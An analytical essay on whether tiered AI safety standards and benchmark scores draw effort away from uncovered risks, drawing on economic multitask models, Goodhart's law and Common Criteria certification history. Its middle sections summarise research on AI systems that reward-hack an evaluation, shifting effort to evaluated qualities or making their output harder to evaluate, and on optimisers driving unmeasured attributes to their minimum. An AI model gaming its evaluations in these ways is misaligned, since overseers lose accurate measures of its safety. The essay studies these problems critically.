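# Do tiered AI safety standards and benchmark scores draw attention away from the risks they leave out?

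## What levels and scores certify, and what would count as displacement

A safety standard is a written set of requirements that a product, system or organisation must meet before its makers can claim a certain degree of safety. Many standards are tiered, which means they have ordered levels, and higher levels require stronger protection or stronger proof. Computer security has had tiered standards for decades. Since 2023 they have spread to artificial intelligence, where developers publish policies that tie the strength of their safeguards to the abilities of their models. Developers also publish scores, mostly results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models.

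The scope of a level or score is the set of risks, systems and conditions that somebody examined. Some critics of tiered standards complain that a given standard leaves out a given risk. Others make the causal claim that the standard draws money, staff and attention away from the risks it leaves out, so that people handle those risks worse than they would have without the standard. Critics often make both claims together, although the causal claim needs much more evidence.

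### Four kinds of ladder

Some tiered standards are based on what a model can do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Such policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, usually contain capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them, such as being able to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3), which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines as sets of technical and operational measures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of them with capability thresholds. The European Union's code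 of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for signatories to define measurable "systemic risk tiers", and California's Senate Bill 53 expressly allows tiered thresholds.

Anthropic's own levels are only partly in force by late 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company still uses them to name the safeguards around existing models. For future capabilities, it dropped lists of required controls as "overly rigid" and now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about its risks. The policy as a whole is still active, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a change to its goals on 19 October 2026.

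RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. The levels are ranked by the attackers a laboratory could hold off. SL1 is enough against amateurs, and SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states at full effort. The levels measure security but don't oblige laboratories to reach it. Anthropic, for instance, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" to the whole industry for some of the most dangerous capabilities, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone.

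The Common Criteria, a 1999 international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven levels of proof, called Evaluation Assurance Levels (EAL1 to EAL7). Microsoft's *Overview* of its Windows 2000 certification explains that a higher level means more confidence that a product's security functions work correctly. The 2022 edition still defines all seven levels.

Graded scores have no levels until someone sets a threshold. For example, a model might answer 71% of a benchmark's questions acceptably and its successor 78%, and a company might require stronger safeguards starting at 75%. According to METR, two of the twelve companies, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on benchmark scores in this way, while most of the others rely more on qualitative descriptions and judgement.

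Even a threshold that looks numerical takes judgement to apply. Anthropic treats one of its thresholds, on the automation of AI research, as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and if automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR had calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". Zinner also reports that, five days after METR's review,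 Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Someone told only "met" or "not met" would not learn how close the estimate was to the threshold.

### Depth and breadth

A higher level usually adds depth within a fixed scope and seldom adds breadth. The Common Criteria separate the two. A protection profile sets out the requirements for a class of product, and the EAL indicates how much confidence the evaluation gives that the product meets them. Windows 2000 reached EAL4, with an extra requirement for fixing flaws, against a profile for operating systems. Microsoft widened the scope by also submitting functions beyond that profile, including encrypted files and private network connections. If Windows 2000 had instead reached EAL5 on the original profile alone, buyers would have learned more about the functions in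 the profile but nothing about the others. Microsoft cautioned that a certified product is not necessarily free of vulnerabilities.

RAND's security levels have the same limit. A laboratory at SL5, the highest level, would have very strong protection against the theft of its model weights, but that protection would not stop a paying customer from using the model through an ordinary account to plan a fraud.

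The scope of a level can also shrink while its name stays the same. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involved many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards would achieve more easily than theft, and that few employees were in a position to steal the model anyway. That reasoning may well be right, but the standard covered fewer kinds of attacker after 14 May 2025 than before.

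There are exceptions to the pattern, since designers can choose to add breadth at higher levels. For models that could help design novel biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels for audits of AI companies, with auditors at higher levels examining more of the company and examining it more rigorously.

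### Ten hazards and two tiers

Suppose a technology has ten hazards, each with 10 units of expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size). A standard covers four of them. Tier 1 halves the harm from those four, and tier 2 cuts it to a tenth of the original.

| Situation | Covered harm | Uncovered harm | Total | Uncovered share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 40 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
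| Tier 1 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| Tier 2 | 4 | 60 | 64 | 94% |
| Tier 2, uncovered harm up by 27% | 4 | 76 | 80 | 95% |

No tier reduces the 60 units of uncovered harm, and a tier 3 that eliminated the covered harm would prevent only 4 more units than tier 2. The uncovered share of remaining harm, shown in the last column, rises steeply even where nobody has neglected anything. At tier 2, 94% of the remaining harm comes from hazards outside the standard because the standard has reduced the harm from those inside it. A critic who points out that most of the remaining danger lies outside the scope may therefore be describing the effect of a standard that works.

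If moving from tier 1 to tier 2 causes some neglect of uncovered risks, the move can still reduce total harm. It reduces covered harm by 16 units, so total harm rises only if uncovered harm increases by more than 16 units, or about 27% of its initial 60. If neglect raises uncovered harm by 10%, or 6 units, displacement has occurred, but total harm is still lower at tier 2 (70 units) than at tier 1 (80 units). Uncovered harm would have to rise by 60% to make tier 2 worse than having no standard.

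The general rule is short. Write C for the harm that the standard covers, before any tier applies, and U for the uncovered harm. Let r₁ and r₂ be the fractions of C that remain at the two tiers. The climb does net damage when uncovered harm grows by a proportion greater than

(r₁ − r₂) × C / U.

With the numbers above, this is 0.4 × 40/60, or about 27%. If the standard covered eight of the ten hazards, uncovered harm would have to rise by 160% before the climb did net damage; if it covered only two, 10% would be enough. A little displacement can therefore cancel the benefit of a narrow standard. Because C and U measure harm rather than the number of hazards, the result also depends heavily on whether the standard's writers picked the worst hazards.

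In the same example, covering more hazards at a lower tier can leave less total harm than covering fewer at a higher tier. Tier 1 protection on eight hazards leaves 40 units of harm from covered hazards and 20 from uncovered ones. The total of 60 is slightly better than the result for tier 2 protection on four hazards. The example doesn't include prices, so we can't tell whether the broader protection would cost more.

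It also ignores that real hazards are unequal and interact, and that nobody knows their expected harm to within 27%. Nor does harm necessarily rise in proportion to the effort lost. Suppose all the existing work on the six uncovered hazards keeps each of them at 10 units instead of 12. If moving up to tier 2 ended all that work, uncovered harm would rise by only 20%, and total harm would still fall. Displacement does the most damage where the lost work was very effective.

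### Gap, selective improvement, displacement, false reassurance, gaming

Suppose a hygiene inspector visits a restaurant once a year and grades it from 0 to 5. The inspector checks the kitchen but not the fire exits. This leaves a **coverage gap**, a risk outside the scope of the test, whether the owner keeps the exits clear or chains them shut.

To get a better grade, the owner pays a cleaner to scrub the kitchen but leaves the exits as they were. This is **selective improvement**, where the measured part gets better and the unmeasured part does not change. Diners are safer because the kitchen is cleaner. One may regret that the money was not spent on the exits, but the inspection has not made the exits any worse.

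Suppose instead that the owner makes time for scrubbing by dropping a monthly check of the exits that she would otherwise have kept up. Only this case is **displacement**, a fall in the effort or attention that an uncovered risk receives, compared with what it would have received without the standard or score. An inspection can also have the opposite effect, a spillover, which is an improvement in something that nobody measured. For example, she might clear boxes out of the kitchen corridor for hygiene and also free an escape route.

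**False reassurance** is a mistake made by the person who reads the grade. A diner sees the 5 on the door and assumes that somebody has checked the building for fire safety. He can be wrong even if the owner maintains her fire exits, so false reassurance can occur without displacement. But it can also cause displacement, for example if an overloaded fire officer skips every restaurant that has a 5. Brundage and colleagues describe a version of this mistake in AI, which they call an abstraction error, where someone tests one component in isolation and then treats the result as a verdict on the whole system or company.

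In **gaming**, the owner learns the date of the visit, cleans the night before and neglects the kitchen for the rest of the year. Her grade rises without any improvement in hygiene, which the inspector set out to measure.

Gaming is the usual illustration of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Most people know the law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The grade was a reasonably good measure of hygiene, but it became a worse one once owners started trying to raise it.

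Writers on AI safety sometimes stretch Goodhart's law to cover displacement, which blurs a useful difference between displacement and gaming. Gaming makes a score inaccurate about what it measures. Under displacement, the score can be accurate while something it doesn't measure is neglected, as when a restaurant owner keeps her kitchen clean by spending less time on the fire exits. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Unannounced visits deal with an owner who cleans only when she expects an inspection, but they do nothing for the fire exits and might even push her to take more hours away from them.

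### What each kind of evidence can establish

The easiest evidence to gather is a count of the topics each policy covers. In METR's comparison of twelve company policies, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's list manipulation or persuasion as a threat. The omission from the other ten does not show that those companies neglect manipulation, still less that their policies led them to. A company may address it outside the policy. Anthropic writes that its policy concentrates on catastrophic risks and is "not designed to be comprehensive", and that a separate usage policy and its research on social effects deal with other concerns.

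Measuring displacement requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the standard, which nobody can observe. Budget shares are a poor substitute. Suppose a safety team has four people working on covered risks and six on uncovered ones, and a new standard persuades management to hire five more people, all for covered risks. The share of staff on uncovered risks drops from 60% to 40%, but the same six people are doing the same work, so there appears to be no displacement. However, if management had been about to hire two people for uncovered risks and cancelled those posts because of the standard, then the standard displaced two posts, and staff numbers from before and after would not show it.

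Measurements before and after a standard therefore need a comparison group of similar organisations or tasks that the standard did not affect. Otherwise, a decline in unmeasured work that appears to result from the standard could have begun earlier for other reasons. A good comparison group lets researchers estimate both the gain in measured work and any loss in unmeasured work.

Accident investigators start from a harm and trace its cause. They can establish that the cause lay outside what the auditors had examined, and messages and testimony sometimes show that people relied on a certificate unrelated to the cause. Such findings are good evidence of a gap and of false reassurance, but weak evidence of how often either occurs, because investigations don't cover the accidents that a standard prevented.

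An economic model can show under what conditions a sensible manager would take effort away from unmeasured work, but not that any manager did. Experiments come closest to providing the missing comparison, because researchers randomly assign people to see a score or not, and the group that doesn't see it represents the world without the standard. But the tasks are usually short and artificial, and the results don't affect the participants' careers.

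Developers sometimes report that a measurable requirement crowded out work it did not measure. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months, explaining in its changelog that the schedule had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that one round of tests finished three days late and was better for the delay. This evidence is limited because Anthropic wanted the longer interval, did not quantify the loss, and described harm to the quality of testing rather than neglect of a hazard outside the policy's scope. Still, the people who ran the tests were comparing the work they did with the work they would otherwise have done, and a count of topics does not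 include that comparison.

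## Theory: when rewarding measured safety work reduces the rest

Anthropic staff found that a fixed testing schedule crowded out better work, a trade-off that economists had modelled decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when someone has several duties but is rewarded for only some of them. In their model, rewarding the measured duties can reduce effort on the others, leave it unchanged or even increase it, depending mostly on whether more work on one duty makes the others harder or easier to do.

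### Teachers and builders

In the model, an agent chooses how much effort to put into each task. These efforts bring a benefit B to a principal, such as an employer or a regulator, and cost the agent C. The principal cannot observe effort directly, only signals that contain random error, and some tasks give no usable signal. Pay is a linear function, αx + β, where x is the signal, α the rate of reward and β a fixed wage. The agent picks the efforts that maximise expected pay minus the cost of effort and a penalty for uncertain income. With one signal the penalty is ½rα²σ², where r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error.

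Holmstrom and Milgrom's main illustration is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but miss qualities such as curiosity and creative thinking. If teachers divide the same hours between the two, a bonus for scores moves hours towards the tested skills. Nobody can pay directly for teaching the untested qualities, so the only way to encourage it through pay is to shrink the bonus. In some versions of the model, the best bonus is zero even when the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

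Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest example is a builder working on someone's home. The homeowner could offer a bonus for finishing on time, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, that, pay aside, the builder doesn't mind which task he spends his time on, and that he will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee. Under these assumptions, any bonus for punctuality would lead him to put all his effort into finishing on time, so the best contract has no bonus.

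### A developer with two safety tasks

A smaller version of the model shows how the result changes between these extremes. Suppose an AI developer puts effort a into a measured safety task and effort b into an unmeasured one, and chooses them to maximise

wa + mb − ½(a² + b²) − gab.

Here w is the reward that customers, regulators or the press might give for the measured task, and m is the developer's own concern for the unmeasured task. The term ½(a² + b²) makes each further unit of effort harder than the last. The number g, between −1 and 1, measures how much the tasks compete. Work on one task makes work on the other harder when g is positive and easier when g is negative.

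At the maximum, a small change in either effort gains nothing, which gives two conditions:

w − a − gb = 0 and m − b − ga = 0.

The condition on the right rearranges to b = m − ga. Putting that into the other gives a = w − gm + g²a, and therefore

a = (w − gm) / (1 − g²) and b = (m − gw) / (1 − g²).

These solutions hold as long as neither effort comes out negative. With m = 1 they give the following.

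| Relation between tasks | Reward w | Measured effort a | Unmeasured effort b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing (g = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Competing (g = 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Competing (g = 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Independent (g = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Independent (g = 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Supporting (g = −0.5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Supporting (g = −0.5) | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 5 |

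If a new standard raises w from 1 to 1.5, a developer with competing tasks halves its unmeasured effort, b, which is displacement. At w = 2 it abandons the unmeasured task altogether. With independent tasks, raising w to 1.5 leaves b at 1, so the improvement is selective. With supporting tasks, the same increase raises b from 2 to 2.33 even though the standard doesn't reward unmeasured effort, which is a spillover.

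Under the equation b = m − ga, each additional unit of measured effort a reduces unmeasured effort b by g units. At g = 0.5, the standard therefore does net harm only if a unit of unmeasured effort prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit of measured effort. The previous section's break-even rule took the size of this displacement as given, whereas here it follows from the developer's choices.

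For these costs, and with exact measurement, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward reduces to w = B₁ − gB₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of measured and of unmeasured effort. If a regulator puts B₁ at 2 and B₂ at 1, it should set w at 2 when the tasks are independent (g = 0), at 1.5 when g is 0.5, and at 2.5 when g is −0.5, which is more than the measured task is worth by itself. If B₂ were 4 and g were 0.5, the best reward would be zero. Measurement errors also lower the best reward, because a noisy reward exposes the developer to risk.

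Including a risk in a benchmark does not guarantee that laboratories will work on it. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the multitask model to benchmarks. In its model, an AI laboratory chooses among training activities, each of which can improve results on several benchmark items at once. The paper shows that the best weight for an item depends on its social value, how efficiently the laboratory can improve it and how noisy its results are. Most benchmarks weight every item equally. Using a family of models with 4 billion parameters, Haupt and colleagues estimated that training on example answers was the most efficient way to improve half of the items, while more of the initial training on raw text was most efficient for only 14%. They infer that equal weights would steer laboratories towards the items best improved by training on example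 answers. Their items test general abilities rather than safety, but the same reasoning would apply to a safety score if results on some hazards were easier to improve than others.

### What makes safety tasks compete or help each other

Safety tasks compete when they need the same scarce resource. A specialist who spends a week testing whether a model can help with biological weapons cannot spend that week studying how it manipulates users. Large evaluations use computing time that another team may want. Time before a release is often the tightest constraint, because hiring staff or renting more computing capacity takes longer than the deadline allows.

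Other tasks support each other because they share equipment or habits. A system that logs and searches conversations for signs of weapons work can also look for fraud with little extra effort. Access controls that protect model weights from theft also make it harder for an employee to tamper with a model. A culture in which engineers report problems without fear helps with hazards that no standard lists. Requiring companies to build shared equipment and habits is therefore more likely to reduce risks beyond the one targeted than requiring them to test for a single hazard.

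Rewarding one safety measure may not encourage another, even if the two are more valuable together. An alarm is worth more to the public if somebody is ready to respond to it, but in Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations, interactions in the agent's costs determine how effort responds to rewards. If the alarm doesn't make the response team cheaper to run, rewarding the alarm gives the developer no extra reason to fund the team.

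Organisations can also reduce the competition between measured and unmeasured work by giving them to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two workers share many tasks, the employer does best to give the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, and to offer strong rewards only for the easily measured ones. An AI company could similarly assign a separate team to the risks that its framework leaves out. This would keep measured work from taking up that team's time, though both teams would still depend on the same executives for staff and computing time.

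### What a tier adds to a smooth score

A smooth score rewards every additional unit of measured effort, while a tier gives one reward, at the threshold. Holmstrom and Milgrom justify their linear reward with the case of an agent who works continuously and can see results accumulate. The efficient contract for such an agent calls for steady effort whatever the results so far, and a linear reward produces that steady effort. Under a tier, the reward for another hour of work depends on how far away the threshold is.

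To see the effect in the two-task model, add a prize R for any developer whose measured effort reaches a level L, with nothing for falling short and nothing more for going beyond. A developer that would otherwise choose effort a* loses ½(1 − g²)(L − a*)² by climbing to L, so it climbs only if R is larger than that. Let g be 0.5, L be 1.33 and R be 0.2. The longest climb worth making is then about 0.73. Consider three developers that differ only in the reward they already receive for measured work:

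| Effort without the tier | Gap to the threshold | Response | Unmeasured effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| a* = 0.4 | 0.93 | Does not try | Stays at 0.8 |
| a* = 0.67 | 0.67 | Climbs to 1.33 and stops | Falls from 0.67 to 0.33 |
| a* = 1.4 | None | Already qualifies | Stays at 0.3 |

Only the developer within reach of the threshold reduces its unmeasured effort, whereas a smooth increase in w of 0.5 would have reduced it at all three developers. A school judged on its pass rate has a similar reason to concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark. The difference between a threshold and a smooth reward is less sharp in practice, because a developer unsure how an assessor will judge it has reason to aim a little above the threshold, and a ladder with many closely spaced tiers behaves much like a smooth score.

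Capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks reverse the incentive. A model that crosses a threshold needs more expensive safeguards, so a developer concerned only with cost would prefer its model to score just below it. That creates a temptation to test less thoroughly or to treat a borderline result as below the threshold, which is closer to gaming the measurement than to displacing unmeasured safety work.

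### Four variants of Goodhart's law, and when a proxy backfires

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms with different causes. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a proxy (what one can measure) diverges from the goal (what one wants).

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise that happens to raise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Similarly, the developer with the highest safety score is probably less safe than its score suggests, which gives false reassurance even if no one has gamed the score or diverted effort from unmeasured safety work.

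The extremal variant arises when selection reaches conditions in which the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Wind gauges, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skills and so makes the scores a worse measure of what pupils know. The adversarial variant involves other people with aims of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which they treat as possibly legendary, in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

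Breeding cobras to collect a bounty on them is gaming. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention another example in a footnote, a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 after giving pupils test answers to improve her own performance rating. The Goodhart taxonomy has no separate category for displacement, such as when a developer moves staff from unmeasured hazards to measured ones. If the goal is total safety, that move raises the proxy and may lower the goal, so the taxonomy classes it as adversarial, along with cobra breeding. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category.

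In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) propose a division that fits the two problems better. They model an AI system that its makers train against an evaluation. In what they call the Goodhart regime, which corresponds to displacement, the system shifts effort from qualities that nobody evaluates to qualities that somebody does, and the evaluation stays accurate. In the Campbell regime, which corresponds to gaming, the system spends effort making its output harder to evaluate. They prove results only for the Goodhart regime and present their claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures.

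Other mathematical work examines what happens to the goal as people select more strictly on the proxy. Much depends on how common extreme errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, assumed that the error in the proxy was unrelated to the goal. For a proxy whose correlation with the goal is 0.99, their approximation implies that if goal and error both follow bell curves, one can select down to roughly the top one in 50 billion before the proxy stops being informative. If extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve predicts, they suggest that selecting anything narrower than the top 14% can be counterproductive.

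Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is unrelated to the goal, and found two very different outcomes:

- When goal and error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps improving the goal. If the goal's variance is four times the error's and the two are unrelated, the average goal among those selected approaches 80% of the minimum score. Among those selected, the correlation between score and goal still fades to zero, so the score eventually stops being useful for ranking them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.
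- When extreme errors are common and the worst candidates tend to have the largest errors in their favour, stricter selection drives the goal towards its minimum. For one choice of the error's shape, doubling the minimum score eventually cuts the average goal to a quarter.

The harmful case would apply if the least safe developers worked hardest to inflate their scores. A customer who insisted on the very highest score would then tend to pick the least safe supplier. In this model, though, candidates don't respond to the selection, and no effort moves between tasks. The result therefore helps explain the damage from gaming and false reassurance, but not displacement.

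A formal proof that rewarding some work displaces other work needs a limit on resources that both share. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) includes such a limit in its model of a machine that improves a few attributes of the world on a person's behalf. In the paper's example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The system optimises only revenue and engagement.

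If every attribute in the example starts at 4 and has a minimum of 0, the total starts at 16. The system can first use spare attention to raise revenue and engagement to 5.8 each, which lifts the total to 19.7. After that, it can raise them further only by taking attention from diversity and well-being. It ends with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at 0, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. They also identify the conditions under which the person ends up worse off than at the start, one of which is that a missing attribute can become bad enough.

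Companies seldom resemble that machine, which gives no weight to the missing attributes and never stops optimising. Moderate pressure can leave people better off, as the rise to 19.7 shows. A similar theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that an AI system with limited abilities can improve on the present by pursuing an imperfect proxy, even when a much more capable system pursuing the same proxy would cause a catastrophe. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, however, that nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They also regard the harmful case as the plausible default. The theorems don't establish whether it is, because the outcome depends on how a proxy's errors are distributed, which would have to be measured for each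 proxy.

### Budgets, motives and new measures

The strongest predictions of displacement assume a fixed budget. Wang and Huang prove that under such a budget an optimised AI system puts less effort into unevaluated qualities than its principal would want. This shortfall counts as displacement only because their model assumes that the system always uses its whole budget and, without an evaluation, would divide it exactly as its principal wished. A company with no standard to meet might instead spend less on safety.

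Total effort is not fixed in the two-task model either. When w rises from 1 to 1.5 at g = 0.5, measured effort grows by 0.67, and only half of that comes out of unmeasured work. If total effort were fixed, all of it would. Safety budgets are probably close to fixed in the weeks before a release but much less so over several years, so the theory predicts more displacement soon after a new requirement arrives than later.

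Displacement depends just as much on the assumption that people willingly do some work without a bonus, which sets Holmstrom and Milgrom's model apart from older ones. If the developer's motivation, m, is zero and the tasks compete, it does no unmeasured work to begin with, so a standard has nothing to displace. Conscientious developers have the most unmeasured work to lose. If the tasks complement each other, a standard might even lead an indifferent developer to do some unmeasured work. For example, with m = 0, g = −0.5 and w = 1, its unmeasured effort is 0.67.

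The model also holds m constant, although a standard could change it. If the standard made managers take safety more seriously and raised m from 1 to 1.25, the increase would offset the whole loss that competition between tasks causes at w = 1.5. If a certificate instead falsely reassured managers that they had done enough, and m fell to 0.75, unmeasured effort would drop by a quarter even with g at zero, where the tasks share no resources.

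Regulators can respond to neglect by measuring more tasks, but this can reduce effort on the tasks still unmeasured. In a version of the model with three tasks that compete with each other at g = 0.5, each task starts with a weight of 1 and receives 0.5 units of effort. Raising the weight of one task to 1.5 increases its effort to 1.25 and cuts the others to 0.25 each. If the regulator then gives one of the neglected tasks a weight of 1.5 as well, both measured tasks receive 1 unit and the unmeasured task receives nothing, though total effort rises from 1.75 to 2.

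Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can still gain from the machine's work by repeatedly updating the proxy based on how resources are currently divided, even if the machine behaves as unhelpfully as the rules permit. A regulator in that position has to either find out which risks have lost attention since the last revision, including risks that nobody scores, or vary the tests unpredictably so that developers cannot tell which work will count.

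The number of things to check may also grow faster than the budget for checking them. Wang and Huang argue that when an AI system has more tools, evaluators need to test how the tools interact as well as how each one works alone. If every pair interacts, there are at least 55 things to evaluate with 10 tools and at least 210 with 20. If only a tenth of the pairs interact, the figure for 20 tools is 39, so the burden depends heavily on a fraction that Wang and Huang assume rather than measure.

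## Case histories from security certification

Computer-security evaluators have long had more to check than anyone will pay for, so they agree beforehand on what to examine. The best public record of the results comes from the Common Criteria, under which national bodies have issued more than 5,000 certificates in about 25 years.

### How an evaluation fixes what gets checked

An agency that buys a firewall can't take it apart and audit it, so it relies on a certificate. From July 2002, according to *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005), US agencies could buy commercial products for national security systems only if the products had passed a Common Criteria evaluation or, for cryptographic modules, a check under the American standard FIPS 140.

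An evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the work from his time as an evaluator at an American laboratory. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The vendor draws a boundary around the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. It then writes a security target, which lists the product's security claims and the assumptions about its surroundings. Many vendors take the claims from a protection profile for their class of product.
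2. The vendor assembles evidence, including descriptions of the product's interfaces and instructions for administrators.
3. The laboratory, which the vendor chooses and pays, follows those instructions until the product is in its evaluated configuration. This is one exact version with one group of settings, and it stays frozen from then on.
4. Evaluators test the claims. If the security target lists twelve encryption options, they count what the device really offers and may find nine. They also search for known weaknesses and try to exploit them.
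5. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. It publishes the security target and a certification report, but keeps the laboratory's detailed technical report confidential.

The EAL determines how much of this checking the laboratory does. EAL1 involves little more than confirming that the functions work as described. Drawing on the official methodology, Jarvis (2004) explains in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that at EAL4 evaluators also study the design, read a sample of the source code, run their own tests and check that the product can resist an attacker of low ability. EAL7 requires formal, mathematical verification.

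A vendor can exclude a risk from evaluation by stating an assumption that rules it out. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites a network camera whose certification report states that attackers "have no chance" to connect a malicious device to its local network. The evaluators therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface.

Janovsky and colleagues also mention anecdotal evidence that some vendors narrow the boundary to leave evaluators less to attack, instead of fixing the product. This is gaming, because the vendor gets its certificate without providing the security that buyers expect of a certified product. It would also be displacement if the vendor would have fixed the product without a certificate to earn, but the anecdotes don't show that.

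### Windows 2000

Windows 2000 received its EAL4 certificate on 25 October 2002. Microsoft said this was the highest level of any commercial operating system, according to a Reuters story that Gutmann (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, forwarded to a cryptography mailing list. RCPmag's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) lists Sun's Solaris at EAL4 in November 2000, so Windows had only matched a rival. Most countries accepted one another's certificates only up to EAL4, so vendors of ordinary commercial software had little reason to go higher.

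The certificate applied to Windows 2000 with its third service pack and one further fix, running on named models of Compaq and Dell computers. Evaluators did not examine the operating system's e-mail services, web-based applications or firewall functions. In the security target, Microsoft assumed that a single administration controlled the whole network and that other people would protect the communication lines.

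The US National Security Agency (NSA) had written the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP) in 1999, using government requirements from 1985. CAPP required only EAL3, so Microsoft underwent a deeper evaluation than it had to. But the evaluation kept CAPP's assumptions about attackers. CAPP was meant for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from "inadvertent or casual attempts" to break in. It expressly excluded determined, well-funded attackers.

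In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, an operating-system researcher at Johns Hopkins University, criticized both the profile and the level. He wrote that the profile meant, in plain English, "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", and don't install software unless you trust its developer completely. He argued that an EAL alone is useless to a buyer. Someone who needs a program that paints the screen black gains nothing from one that paints it red, however carefully a laboratory has confirmed the red. He also dismissed EAL4 as a review of paperwork, like an accounting audit in which nobody checks the numbers. Shapiro was building a rival operating system, but he conceded that CAPP was the most complete standard profile available and that Linux was no better.

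Rick Smith, who had been through several evaluations, replied in the RISKS Digest (2002) that laboratories do check the numbers at EAL4. A vendor has to show that its tests cover every security requirement it claims. Smith wrote that few home inspectors try to set fire to the curtains, but an EAL4 evaluator has to if the security target describes them as flameproof. Jarvis added that, contrary to Shapiro's claim, the methodology requires evaluators to read some of the code. Jarvis thought people who compare products by EAL alone misunderstood the scheme, because the level indicates confidence in the stated claims and buyers have to read the security target to learn what those claims are.

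Shapiro was wrong about the rules for EAL4. He may have been nearly right about how much code evaluators read, because they choose the size of their sample and Windows 2000 was very large. Jarvis recalled an estimate of 60 million lines, so even a 1% sample would be 600,000 lines. Shapiro's critics hardly disagreed with him about the protection profile, CAPP. Smith accepted that EAL4 was not an especially strong statement, "particularly given the protection profile being used", and Jarvis agreed that CAPP was not enough for a computer on the Internet.

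The case is therefore good evidence of a coverage gap. There is also some evidence of false reassurance, mostly from the seller. When Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 reached EAL4 three years later, a Microsoft employee's blog post, *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4*, presented the rating as "a measure of how secure" they were. Another employee, Urs, welcomed the "credibility on the market" in *Windows Platform Common Criteria Certification (EAL4)*. These posts show what buyers were told, but not how many believed it. A trade article, Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), wrongly understated the rating, saying that levels up to EAL4 do not require any evaluation of the software.

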